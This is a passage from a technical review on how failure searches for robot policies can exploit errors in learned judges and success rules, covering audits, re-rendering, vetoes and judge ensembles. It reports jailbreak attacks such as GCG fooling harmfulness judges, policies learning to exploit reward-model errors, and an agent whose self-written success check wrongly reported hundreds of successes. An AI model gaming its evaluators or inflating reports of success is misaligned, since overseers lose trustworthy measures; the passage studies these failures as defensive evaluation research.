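Human ratings of flagged answers also stayed roughly level as the attacks progressed. This is partly because StrongREJECT had already screened out most outright refusals, so even the early answers in the sample tended to be harmful.

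The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. The judges' average accuracy, which the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another, was little better than guessing. For answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the judge JailJudge ranked a harmful answer above a harmless one 64% of the time under GCG but only 48% under GCG-REINFORCE, the attack that learns from a judge's feedback.

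StrongREJECT had already flagged every answer in the sample as harmful, so these accuracies do not describe the judges' ordinary performance. The sample had few easy refusals, and its harmless answers were all ones that StrongREJECT had misjudged. A failure search creates a similar sample, since it passes on only what its judge has flagged. Because the sample contains no unflagged answers, it cannot be used to estimate how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed. The other four judges all date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

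The paper also gives inconsistent totals, with 6,642 labelled answers in the abstract and 6,442 in its list of contributions. The first figure matches the 2,370 answers the researchers labelled themselves plus the 4,272 they paid others to label. The paper describes 1,437 answers as harmful and 5,205 as harmless but swaps their percentages, calling the harmful ones 78% of the total. If the counts are right, only 22% of the answers StrongREJECT flagged were harmful. The paper also reports fewer answers at each higher rating, which supports the 22% figure.

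### Judges that nobody was trying to exploit

A judge can become less reliable even when its score plays no part in the optimisation. In the main experiment of *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, the controller learned only from attempts that the simulator had confirmed as successes. The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, assessed attempts from the front camera's view, and its verdicts had no effect on training.

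Over 20 repetitions, training raised the controller's success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. The failures of interest, "hovers" in which the gripper still held the cube above the tray floor at the end, fell from 15.9% of attempts to 1.8%. But the judge accepted 50.0% of the remaining hovers as successes, compared with 31.1% without training.

The judge had not changed, but the share of hovers below the tray's rim had risen from 31.3% to 52.6%. The rim stands 20 millimetres above the tray's floor, and once the bottom of the cube drops below the rim, the front camera may no longer show the gap underneath. In a separate test with 40 scenes, the judge accepted none of 160 hovers above the rim and 148 of 160 below it.

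An earlier check had missed this blind spot. The researchers had tested the judge on a fixed set of failures, and it accepted none of them in this task and camera view. All the hovers in that set were above the rim.

Learning from successes explains only part of the shift. When the researchers refitted the controller to all its attempts, including failures, the share of hovers the judge accepted still rose to 41.4%, about half of the full increase. The controller's design probably contributed, because it used the same height setting whether it released the cube or kept holding it, so learning to place the cube lower also lowered the hovers. A neural policy might not behave this way. The final figure is also based on only 175 hovers.

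Undetected hovers fell from 5.0% of attempts to 0.9%, so the trained controller was safer overall to use with this judge. But a scenario search that used this judge would tend to miss one of the few faults the controller still had.

A second case comes from *SEAR*, in which Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that write robot control programs, test them and save what works for later tasks. In one mode, the agent had no judge and had to write its own success check. In one run, Claude Opus 5 calibrated its check on sixteen attempts. The three failures among them involved no movement, so the agent had no example of a failure in which something moved.

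The check then reported 699 successes, and 91% of them were wrong. A reported success ended the attempt, so in 637 attempts the robot never tried the grasp again. The agent recorded the verdict in its notes, and the agent's later sessions treated it as established. The agent's final score was 4.6%, while two other runs with the same set-up scored 15.5% and 23.6%. Some of this gap may be luck, because two runs with identical set-ups elsewhere in the study differed by 20.9 points.

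In both cases the judge accepted failures as successes. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for robots and other machines, found the same tendency in most studies that report the direction of a learned judge's errors. One of its examples is disputed because it depends on what a positive means in *RoboTwin 2.0*. Li, Luo and colleagues took it to mean a detected success, in which case the observer passed 61 of 101 failed runs. If it means a detected failure, the observer instead raised many false alarms.

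Failure verdicts can be quite reliable when no search has selected them. In *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026), a model used camera images to judge whether a robot had completed each step of a task, such as driving up to a radio. Two of the researchers judged a sample of the same images without seeing the model's verdicts. They confirmed 20 of the 21 failure verdicts on which they could agree. With so few cases, the true share of correct failure verdicts could be as low as about 76%. The two researchers also had only the images to go on, so they could not have caught an error caused by something hidden from the cameras.

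### The oracles in published robot searches

Published failure searches for robot policies mostly avoid learned judges. Kanwal and colleagues tested four policies on picking up objects in simulation, and counted a run as a success if the robot had grasped and lifted the target. They used a learned classifier only to choose the next scene. Their search varied the type, position and orientation of the objects, but not the lighting. They list the single task, the seven objects, the use of simulation and the randomness of the runs as limitations, but do not list errors in the success rule.

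*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched for unsafe behaviour instead of failed tasks. It put a hazard such as a knife into an ordinary scene and moved it, step by step, towards the path of the robot's gripper. A state predicate determined whether the unsafe event had happened. Within ten steps, the search triggered the target event in 64.9% to 95.5% of runs, depending on the policy.

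This search stops as soon as the predicate reports the event, so a faulty predicate could end it on a false finding. Zhang and colleagues ran each scenario ten times with different random seeds, which would reveal a one-off error but not one that recurs every time. They also rejected hazard positions that made objects overlap or the scene collapse. Their main text gives no error rate for the predicates.

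They did check whether the policies had broken down. In most unsafe runs, the robot had either finished its task or at least handled one of the objects involved. In tests on real Franka arms, the robots grasped a knife or knocked over cups in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task, so at least some of these hazards are not artefacts of the simulator.

Liu and colleagues' search is the most relevant to the dark-scene problem because it changed the lighting, but it also relied on simulator state for its verdicts, as did Uesato and colleagues' search. A dark image cannot mislead rules that check simulator state, although the defects Song and colleagues confirmed show that such rules can be wrong in other ways. The results of these searches therefore do not show how well a vision-language judge would perform in the same role.

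In September 2026, Wan and colleagues noted that no one in robotics had yet searched a learned verifier for its errors. Two months later, Li and colleagues still found no systematic measurement of how agents exploit judges' errors when searching for robot programs. They list evaluating judges on what a search produces, rather than on a fixed set of runs, as an open problem.

The survey by Jeung and colleagues includes an experiment that resembles a small search for judge errors. They took videos of real robots and changed only the wording of the instruction given to the judge. GPT-5.1 rated the same video a failure under one wording and a success under another in 15.3% of 613 cases where the rewording changed the vocabulary, and in 30.0% of 834 cases where it switched between describing the action and describing its goal. Models built to score robot runs were much more stable.

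A scenario search may vary the wording of the instruction, among other conditions. If it gives each new wording to both the policy and the judge, it could settle on a phrase that makes the judge report a failure whatever the robot does. The experiment does not show how often successful runs would be misjudged this way, because a change of verdict can equally mean that the judge passed a failed run under one of the wordings.

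For occlusion, the closest evidence is the tray-rim test, which the researchers designed by hand after noticing where the judge went wrong. It found failures the judge had missed, not false alarms. For lighting, there seems to be no published search that varies the lamp, uses a learned judge and checks the findings against the simulator. Researchers could do such a study mostly with existing tools. They could run Liu and colleagues' search once with a judge's score and once with the simulator's rule, then measure the share of the judge's top findings that the rule contradicts.

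## Choosing and auditing the judge before the search

A failure search needs a verdict on every run, so testers have reason to choose judges that use few resources. Wan and colleagues compare judges of robot behaviour by availability (how early, how often and with how few resources a tester can get a verdict) and credibility (how much a tester can learn about the task from the verdict). Across the methods they surveyed, credibility falls as availability rises.

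A state predicate takes almost no compute to run once someone has written it, and the lamp cannot cause it to give a wrong verdict. But it works only when success can be written as a rule, which is easier for "the cube is inside the tray" than for "the towels are neatly folded." A learned judge can be applied to both tasks, but the search can change the images the judge relies on.

A person usually understands an instruction best, but at one minute per video, judging 10,000 runs would take about 167 hours. People also make mistakes. *FailBench* took its outcome labels from existing datasets, inspected about a quarter of the samples and replaced those whose labels were wrong or ambiguous. A person who watches only the judge's camera can also miss a cube behind an obstacle.

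In simulation, a predicate is therefore the better oracle wherever the task allows one. For the towels, a tester could use a predicate to check whether they are on the shelf and a learned judge to decide only whether they are neat. Bad lighting could then corrupt only the verdict on neatness. On a physical robot, a learned judge usually has to score the search, and people can supply reference outcomes for a sample of runs.

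### Faults in the rules

A success predicate still needs an audit. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues audited seven simulation benchmarks, including LIBERO, RoboTwin and RoboCasa, and found 22 bugs and four design limitations. They had noticed that some methods that speed up a policy by approximating its computation scored higher than the policy itself. To find out why, they plotted the objects' paths against the region that the predicate counts as success, and watched videos only where something looked wrong. Recording every run would have raised the time per run from 86 to 160 seconds.

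The bugs fall into three groups: instructions that conflict with the rule or the demonstrations, faulty starting conditions, and runs that nobody can reproduce exactly. Several of these bugs produce false failures. In one LIBERO-PRO task, the instruction is to turn on the stove, but the rule requires the stove to be off. In a RoboTwin task, the instruction is only to grab a red block with the left arm, but the rule also requires the robot to hand the block over and place it on a pad. In the shoe task, where the instruction doesn't state the toe direction, accepting both directions raised the original policy's success rate from 65% to 74%.

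Chen and colleagues started from suspicious results, so their count does not show how common such bugs are. Song and colleagues checked all 142 tasks in their three benchmarks and found at least one defect in 49 of them. They also rescored existing policies with repaired rules. The share of recorded failures that turned out to be successes ranged from zero for some policies to 13.0% for one policy on RoboDojo. No search had selected these runs. The errors were concentrated in a few tasks. On the stapler task, the policy Evo-1 had no successes under the original rule but succeeded in most episodes under the repaired one, so a failure search that included this task and used the original rule would have counted every attempt as a failure.

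Li and colleagues cite a similar result from OpenRUA, in which a model writes robot control programs. About a quarter of the failed episodes its developers analysed involved a success condition missing from the instruction or a rule that contradicted it.

A tester can apply Song and colleagues' method to a single rule before a search:

1. A language-model agent writes down what the instruction requires, using only the instruction, and then what the rule accepts, using only the code.
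2. From the differences, it proposes up to four situations that the rule might misjudge.
3. It builds each situation in the simulator and runs the unmodified rule on it.
4. A separate vision-language model, which never receives the code, looks at pictures of the result and decides whether the rule was wrong.

The agent proposed 568 situations, and in 183 of them the rule gave the verdict the agent had predicted. The review step rejected about two-thirds of those. Two human annotators confirmed all 61 reported defects and found no real defects in a sample of 50 rejected cases. The method can still miss defects the agent does not think of.

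Of the 21 defects that caused false failures, 15 came from requirements that the instruction never stated. The other six came from relying on indirect signals, such as the command sent to the gripper instead of the position of its fingers. Song and colleagues repaired the rules by removing unstated conditions and reading the physical state directly. They also made some rules stricter, such as by requiring a success to last for one second. Because stricter rules can create new false failures, Song and colleagues checked that the repaired rules still accepted 1,233 expert demonstrations.

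Even a correct rule gives misleading results if the simulator's physics is wrong. After Zhou and colleagues repaired the false contacts in their simulator, one policy's successes on the five container tasks rose from 89 to 98 out of 100. Physics errors like these also have to be fixed before the search, because auditing the judge would not reveal them.

### How accurate learned judges are

The broadest test of learned judges is *FailBench* (September 2026), which contains 2,197 attempts from 14 public datasets, 12 of which were recorded on real robots. Thirteen models judged whether the robot had succeeded, given the instruction and either a recording or a few still images. The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures detected and the share of successes recognised, so guessing scores 0.50.

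The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77, and Gemma-4-31B-it came second with 0.75. Results varied widely between datasets:

| Type of recording | Best model | Average of all 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes staged by a person on a real robot | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Real robot moving items between bins | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Simulated tasks from Meta-World and LIBERO | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Wide range of skills, with a person controlling the robot | 0.71 | 0.57 |
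| Contact-rich assembly | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The models did well when the outcome was clear from which object had moved, but little better than chance when it depended on physical contact, such as whether a peg was fully inserted. The cube task is closer to the first kind, as long as the camera has a clear view of the tray.

Gemma's written reasoning shows the models' tendency to judge ambiguous evidence as success. In one case, the reasoning raised the question of whether a toy was in a drawer or only at its opening, but Gemma called the attempt a success without resolving it. Gemma's reasoning was also longer on average for wrong answers (1,868 characters) than for right ones (1,464), so more reasoning may not fix the problem.

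RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B, both trained specifically to detect robot failures, did the opposite and called almost everything a failure. On a balanced set of 60 attempts, RoboFAC-7B labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures. Its developers had reported an accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of their test cases were failures, so a model that always answered "failure" would have scored almost the same. As the judge in a failure search, RoboFAC-7B would confirm nearly any scenario as a failure.

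All five specialist failure detectors scored below the general-purpose models they were built from, though two of them only negligibly. Training for failure detection is therefore not a good reason to choose a model. The panel did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

A score of 0.77 also doesn't determine the false-alarm rate. A judge that recognises 99% of successes and detects 55% of failures scores 0.77 and raises false alarms on 1% of successful runs. A judge with those two rates swapped gets the same score but raises false alarms on 45% of successful runs. A tester can't choose between them without measuring false alarms and missed failures separately.

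The judge's verdicts depend on its input as well as its model. In *FailBench*, a model chose the part of the image that would show the outcome, and the judge saw only that part. Cropping corrected 223 of Gemini's verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong, and it raised Gemini's average score from 0.773 to 0.797. The audit should therefore use the same model, prompt, cameras and cropping as the search.

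### Measuring false alarms by condition

To audit the judge, the tester first runs the policy under test in scenarios from the ranges the search will use, and gets the reference outcome of each run from a repaired rule or a person with extra camera views. The tester then counts how many successful runs the judge labels as failures, separately for each type of lighting, level of occlusion, camera and task. The sample also needs failed runs, because a judge that labeled every run a success would raise no false alarms but would miss every failure.

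The pictures used to audit the judge should come from the simulator that the search will use. Wan and colleagues describe a test in which the same judge assessed recorded videos of some tasks and model-generated videos of the same tasks. Its accuracy differed by eight percentage points between the two sets.

Ordinary runs contain few difficult cases. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) therefore built special test sets from 1,117 real-robot videos. One set shows the same run with and without the camera view that reveals the outcome. For a failure search, the tester has to add dark and obstructed scenes on purpose.

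Two benchmarks offer ready-made variations, although they were designed to test policies. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies lighting, camera position, background textures and sensor noise, among other things. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) has 96 settings, including some that hide the gripper or the place where an object should go, corrupt some of the camera frames or remove one camera's view. Chen and colleagues found that *LIBERO-Plus* adds unrelated text to some of its task instructions, which the judge would also receive, so testers should read the instructions before using them.

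Hard conditions also produce few successful runs to test the judge on. Fei and colleagues saw success rates fall from 95% to below 30% after modest changes to the camera or the robot's starting position.

There is little direct evidence on how lighting affects robot judges. *SkillWrapper* (2025) tested a vision-language model's judgements of scenes with two robots, using five object arrangements under each of two lighting conditions. The model did well except in a few very difficult cases, such as objects covered by heavy shadow. Five arrangements are too few to estimate an error rate, but a search that controls the lamp could easily produce such shadow.

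### How many runs the audit needs

If the judge raises no false alarms in *n* independent successful runs, the highest false-alarm rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Successful runs with no false alarm | Upper bound on the false-alarm rate | False alarms this allows in 10,000 successful candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
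| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

If the audit finds no false alarms in 300 runs, there could still be 100 in 10,000 candidates. If the search then reports its 40 top-scoring scenarios, all 40 could be false alarms. If the audit finds three false alarms in 300 runs, the measured rate is 1%, but the true rate could be as high as about 2.6%.

The bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the sample. If 15 of the 300 runs were dark and none of those 15 produced a false alarm, the false-alarm rate in dark scenes could still be as high as 18%. The dark-scene rate is the one that matters when a search moves into dark scenes, so each condition needs a large enough sample of its own.

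Bounding the rate at 1% for one condition takes 299 clean runs. For 95% confidence that the bounds hold for all twelve conditions at once, a Bonferroni correction raises this to 546 runs per condition, or 6,552 altogether. At the 280 seconds per run that Humeniuk and colleagues reported, these would take about 21 days on one machine.

### Re-rendering known successes

Re-rendering reduces the computation needed for the audit because one successful run can supply many test images without running the policy or the physics engine again. The tester loads the stored run, changes the lamp or the judge's camera, renders new images and runs the judge on them. The cube is still in the tray, so the verdict should still be "success".

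This only works if the tester has stored the simulator state for the whole run. Zhou and colleagues recommend that benchmarks record the state at every physics step so that others can replay and check any episode. The same record is enough for re-rendering.

Before changing anything, the tester should re-render each run under its original conditions and check that the picture and the verdict stay the same. Chen and colleagues found two faults that could spoil this comparison. LIBERO does not fix the version of its physics engine, and a different version can change the images. In some RoboCasa tasks, a saved success became a failure on reloading because the success rule used target positions from another scene. The tester should therefore keep the reference outcome from the original run instead of recomputing it.

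Some verdicts will change by chance, and the tester can measure how often by giving the judge the same pictures several times. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) includes this control in a test of reworded instructions, repeating identical calls for 300 video-instruction pairs. If a judge changes its verdict on 2% of repeated pictures and 9% of relit ones, the new lighting accounts for about seven of those nine percentage points.

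Re-rendered pictures of one run are not independent samples. Rendering 30 runs under ten lamp settings gives 300 pictures, but if the judge's errors depend mainly on where the cube came to rest, the bound on its error rate is closer to the 9.5% for 30 runs than to the 1% for 300.

Re-rendering can also show what affects the judge's score. In their drawer experiment, Luo and colleagues copied the simulator state after each run, returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and rendered the scene again. Robometer's average success score for runs that opened the wrong drawer fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while its score for real successes barely changed (0.64 to 0.61). The movement of the wrong drawer had been raising the score. A tester can investigate a false alarm the same way, by removing the shadow or the obstacle from the picture to find out which one causes the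 error.

Some developers try to build this robustness into the judge. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, trained a reward model to separate changes that matter to the task from changes in lighting, background and camera position. In their own analyses, its rewards were robust to such visual changes. A tester would still need to check this on the scenes in the planned search.

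A physical robot has no simulator state to re-render, but the tester can leave the objects where the robot put them and photograph them under different lamps. This tests the judge on the final scene but not on the movement before it.

### Searching the judge for false alarms

A fixed set of lamp settings can easily miss the one that misleads the judge, so the next step is to look for it with a search. The tester takes a successful run *r* and varies only the rendering settings θ, such as the lamp's brightness and angle, to make the judge's failure score *J* as high as possible:

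$$\max_{\theta} \; J\big(\text{render}(r, \theta)\big)$$

Since the robot succeeded in *r*, every score above the failure cut-off is a false alarm. The tester should use the same search algorithm and the same lighting and camera ranges as the planned scenario search, and make at least as many attempts. This is practical because each attempt needs only new pictures and one call to the judge. The test should cover many runs, since the cube may be easy to make out in one corner of the tray and hard in another.

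Wan and colleagues propose a measure of this kind, called "false positives under search". They designed it for training, so it counts failures that the judge accepts. A failure search must instead count successes that the judge rejects.

They take the idea from Ray's (2026) work on language models, *Before the Model Learns the Bug*. Ray wrote automatic checkers for maths answers, tool calls and computer code, deliberately put bugs in them, and generated wrong answers designed to get past them. The buggy maths checker accepted 83% of the wrong answers, while a stricter version accepted none. Ray then ran 100 searches against the maths checker and 100 against the tool-call checker. Within two attempts, 94 of the maths searches and 98 of the tool-call searches had found a wrong answer that the checker accepted, and within four attempts all 200 had.

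Ray planted these bugs, and the searches drew on a fixed set of answer templates, so their speed is weak evidence about robot judges. A tester can still report the same measurements for a robot judge: the share of successful runs for which the search found a false alarm, and the number of attempts it needed. Ray also recommends testing a repaired checker on new variations, since the repair may only work on the old ones.

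In a scenario search, dimming the lamp affects the policy as well as the judge, so the policy may really fail in the darkness that misleads the judge. The tester therefore runs the policy under that lighting to find out whether the search could exploit the judge's error. If the policy succeeds and the judge still reports a failure, the tester has found an oracle-exploiting scenario before the main search starts. The tester can skip this run if only the judge's camera moved, because that doesn't affect the policy.

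Obstacles need more care, because an obstacle drawn into a stored run had no effect on the arm. It should go only where neither the arm nor the cube passed, or the pictures will show one of them passing through it.

The tester can use the same method to look for missed failures, by taking a failed run and searching for lighting that makes the failure score as low as possible.

### Checking whether false alarms would outscore real failures

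The audit may find a few kinds of false alarm that the tester cannot remove, and whether they matter depends on how high the judge scores them. Luo and colleagues devised a check for this to run before training a policy against a judge. They collect one batch of runs from the initial policy, label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score every run with the judge. They flag the judge if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the runs they could replace during training.

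In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure could replace any other run. Wrong-drawer runs scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.32 for all runs, so the check flagged Robometer. The check's predictions were right in all nine main studies, and Luo and colleagues made seven of them before training. The check took 120 to 512 runs, while training once took 5,040.

In a related set of drawer experiments, the difference between the average score of wrong-drawer runs and the average score of all runs correlated at 0.80 with the later change in wrong-drawer failures. The judge's ability to rank successes above wrong-drawer failures correlated with that change at only 0.10.

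The tester can group successful runs by a condition known to cause false alarms, such as an obstacle hiding a cube that is in the tray. The group should include the runs that the judge got right, because a group of only false alarms would have a high average by definition, and the check would flag almost any judge.

The tester then compares the group's average failure score with the averages for all scenarios and for real failures. As in the tilt model, a group that scores above the average for all scenarios becomes more common even in a gentle search. If it also scores above real failures, it tends to displace them in a harder search. Of the two equally accurate judges described earlier, the one that scored false alarms above real failures fails both comparisons, and the other fails only the comparison with all scenarios.

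A group of scenes with a low average score can still include a few very high scores. Suppose the hidden-cube scenes average 0.6, but one in ten scores 0.99, while every real failure scores 0.8. The judge passes the comparison with real failures because 0.6 is below 0.8, but a search that keeps only the highest scores will return only hidden-cube scenes. The tester should also look at the top 20 or so runs in the audit and count how many were successes.

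The check covers only the kinds of error the tester already knows about, which is a good reason to search the judge directly first. No published work appears to have tested this adapted version on a failure search, so the nine correct predictions support it only indirectly.

### When the right verdict is "cannot tell"

Some re-rendered pictures no longer contain enough evidence to tell whether the run succeeded. If the lamp is off, or the obstacle covers the whole tray, the judge should answer "cannot tell". An audit that counts only "success" as correct for every picture of a successful run would mark this answer wrong and give credit for a lucky guess.

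Current judges rarely indicate when they lack the evidence to score a run. Liang and colleagues tested 27 models that score robot runs, and none of them signalled that the decisive view was missing, although one model in their survey, ProgressLM, can answer that a question is unanswerable. The prompt often gives the judge no way to express uncertainty. The one in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards*, for example, asks for a single whole number from 1 to 5.

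The tester can decide which pictures are unreadable by showing them to people who do not know the outcome. A simulator can also calculate how much of the cube and the tray is visible from the judge's camera, although this does not account for darkness.

Counting unreadable pictures separately changes the diagnosis of the judge's errors. Suppose the judge reports a failure for 32 of 300 re-rendered successes, an apparent false-alarm rate of 10.7%. People find 40 of the pictures unreadable, and 30 of the 32 false alarms come from those 40. On the 260 readable pictures, the judge made only two errors, or 0.8%. The judge is accurate on clear pictures but usually reports a failure when the tray is too hard to see. A second camera or a "cannot tell" option would therefore help more than a different model.

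The search also needs a rule for scoring a "cannot tell" verdict. If this verdict counts as a failure, the search will switch off the lamp and report dark scenes as the top failures. A low failure score prevents this, but steers the search away from dark scenes in which the policy may really fail. The tester can instead leave the score blank and get the outcome from another camera or from the simulator state.

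A judge could also avoid every false alarm by always answering "cannot tell". Similarly, in Ray's tests, a standard tool for checking data formats accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls, but only because it had failed to read any of them. The audit should therefore report both the judge's false-alarm rate and how often it gave a definite verdict, with separate figures for dark and obstructed scenes.

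## Running the search so that judge errors pay less

Any audit will miss some of a judge's errors, and a search will move towards them as long as they produce high failure scores. The tester can reduce the gain from these errors by changing how the search obtains and uses its scores. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from policy training and from language models, because no published failure search on robots seems to have compared the options.

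### Giving the judge its own view

In a simulator, the judge can score a run from brighter images than the policy received. The policy runs under the scenario's own lamp. The tester then re-renders the stored run, as in the audit, under fixed bright lighting and from an unobstructed camera, and the judge scores only these images. They show whether the cube is in the tray or on the floor, so darkness raises the score only if the policy fails because it couldn't see the cube. For the same reason, when the search also varies the wording of the instruction, the judge should receive the original wording.

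The closest test is a fix that Luo and colleagues devised for policy training. Their judge already had its own camera, separate from the policy's two, but the policy still learned to exploit the judge's errors. So they trained new policies on Robometer's scores of frames re-rendered with every object not named in the instruction back in its starting position.

| Training reward | Correct stacks (of 128) | Wrong-cube stacks (of 128) | Correct drawer (of 512) | Wrong drawer (of 512) |
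|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 24 | 26 | 88 | 72 |
| Re-rendered, unnamed objects reset | 102 to 106 | 0 | 159 to 162 | 72 to 92 |
| Re-rendered, nothing reset | 1 to 29 | 47 to 91 | 145 | 133 |

The first two rows of trained policies cover three training runs per task, except for the drawer task without the reset, which had only one. On the drawer task, the repaired reward did as well as the simulator's completion signal. On the real robot, policies trained on the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores. Their success rates were about the same.

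Rendering the scene a second time helped only because the second render removed what was misleading the judge. A search that re-renders a dark run under the same dim lamp would get the same false alarm.

Luo and colleagues also tried a simpler fix that changed the instruction and left the images alone. They scored each run once with the correct instruction and once with an instruction naming the wrong drawer, then subtracted the second score from the first. The result ranked successes above wrong-drawer failures only 19% of the time. Robometer's scores distinguished opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but not one drawer from another, so comparing the scores for the two instructions did not show which drawer the robot had opened.

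Re-rendering a few frames is much faster than simulating a whole run, but a clear view doesn't fix every judge error. Robometer's scores for correct stacks depended on where the cube had started, and better lighting would not change that. A fixed camera can also keep missing the same spot, as when the tray rim hid the gap under a hovering cube.

Resetting objects can hide real failures. If the arm knocks over a glass on its way to the tray, putting the glass back removes the evidence. For the cube task, the tester should therefore change the lamp and the camera but leave the objects where they ended up. On a physical robot, the tester can switch on a bright lamp after the policy stops.

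### Letting simulator state overrule the judge

A state predicate can override the judge. If the simulator state shows the cube inside the tray, the search sets the failure score to zero. This removes false alarms about the cube's position with almost no overhead, whether they came from a shadow, an obstacle or a misreading. Overrides are mainly useful when the predicate covers only part of the task.

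A predicate that checks too little will reject real failures. "The cube is inside the tray" is true even when the arm has knocked over the obstacle on the way. If the predicate uses only the cube's horizontal position, it is also true when the gripper is still holding the cube above the tray floor. A judge watching the video might have flagged both failures.

The tester can limit this damage by asking the judge separate questions, such as whether the cube is in the tray, whether the gripper has let go, and whether the arm hit anything. The predicate then overrides only the answer about the cube's position.

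Luo and colleagues tested a veto that gave Robometer's score only if no unnamed object had moved by more than 1 millimetre. This was far too strict, because successful runs usually nudged the other drawers, and 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes broke the rule. Training with the veto cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

That veto withheld credit from real successes, and a bad veto in a failure search would do the same to real failures. A few hundred labelled runs are enough to expose either problem beforehand. For a failure search, the tester applies the veto to the failures in the audit sample and counts how many it would discard. During the search, the tester should also store the vetoed runs and look at some of them.

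### Combining several judges

If judges make different mistakes, a search can score each scenario with several of them and combine the failure scores. The simplest rule is to take the average. Taking the minimum is stricter, because a scenario scores high only if every judge gives it a high score. A disagreement penalty subtracts a measure of the scores' spread, here the standard deviation, from their average. The table applies these rules to four invented versions of the cube scene.

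| What happened | Scores of three judges | Average | Minimum | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cube is on the floor in plain view | 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| The cube is in the tray, but a shadow misleads the first judge | 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| The cube is in the tray, but an obstacle hides it from all three | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The cube is balanced on the rim, and only the second judge notices | 0.3, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

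With only the first judge, the search would rank the shadow above the dropped cube. All three rules correct this, but they all still rank the hidden cube first because the judges share the error. The real failure on the rim gets the same scores as the false alarm from the shadow, so a rule strict enough to reject the false alarm also rejects the real failure.

The minimum also depends heavily on which judges are in the panel. A judge that labels nearly everything a success can block every finding, while one that labels nearly everything a failure, as RoboFAC-7B does, has almost no effect.

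Researchers first studied this defence in the training of language models. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that combining several reward models reduced exploitation but did not end it. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even then, some errors remained because every member made them.

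*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) later confirmed this limit in a language model that learned to solve maths problems with a group of models as its judges. The group's reward rose more smoothly than a single judge's, but in long training runs it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

Averaging shrinks only the errors that judges do not share, and Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much it helps. If *J* judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of this many independent judges:

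$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, three judges are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than two. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language-model judges, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that a ten-judge panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and found that using different model families, prompts or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors.

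A disagreement penalty has no effect when all the judges make the same error, because their scores still agree. Afrin and Shihab prove that it is impossible to detect such an error from the scores alone. If three judges each give a score of 0.9, the cube could be on the floor, or all three could have misread the scene. Only information from outside the panel can distinguish these cases.

*FailBench* measured how much the errors of robot judges overlap. For each pair of its 13 models, it divided the number of attempts that both misjudged by the number that at least one misjudged. The average was 0.28, which suggests that the models mostly misjudge different attempts, but at least one pair shared more errors than chance would predict. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B-it, which each misjudged roughly a quarter of all attempts, overlapped by 0.27, about twice the 0.14 expected if their errors were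 independent.

A majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78 and cost about three times as much as the best model alone, which scored 0.76. On contact-rich assembly, the vote scored only 0.55. Excluding the two models that almost always answer "failure", all eleven remaining models misjudged the same 59 attempts. Those attempts are under 3% of the benchmark, but a search needs to find only a few such cases.

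In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, text judges agreed almost unanimously on some kinds of harmful request and were consistently wrong. The researchers also tested the remaining judge on answers that all the others had misjudged. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% overall to 17% on these answers. A search can select similar cases. *FailBench* measured the overlap in judges' errors on attempts that no search had selected, so a robot panel could do worse in a search than its vote suggests.

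### Improving the evidence

Cropping the footage can help more than adding another judge. In *FailBench*, cropping raised Gemini's average score by 2.3 points without retraining, slightly more than the gain from the three-model vote. A model chose the crop from only four frames and the instruction. Footage from moving cameras, such as those on the robot's wrist, was not cropped.

Cropping raised the score by 10.7 points on one set of simulated tasks, probably because the important object was small in a wide view. It lowered the score by 2.0 points on the other simulated set and by 4.5 points on real bin-picking. With Gemma as the judge, the same crops produced no gain on the simulated tasks where Gemini had gained most. These scores combine false alarms and missed failures, so they do not show how much cropping would help a failure search.

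In simulation, the tester already knows where the tray is and can place a virtual close-up camera above it. This also avoids relying on a model to choose the crop, since the model can choose badly in a dark scene and the search could then exploit those mistakes too. A close-up hides whatever happens elsewhere on the table, so the judge should also receive the wide view.

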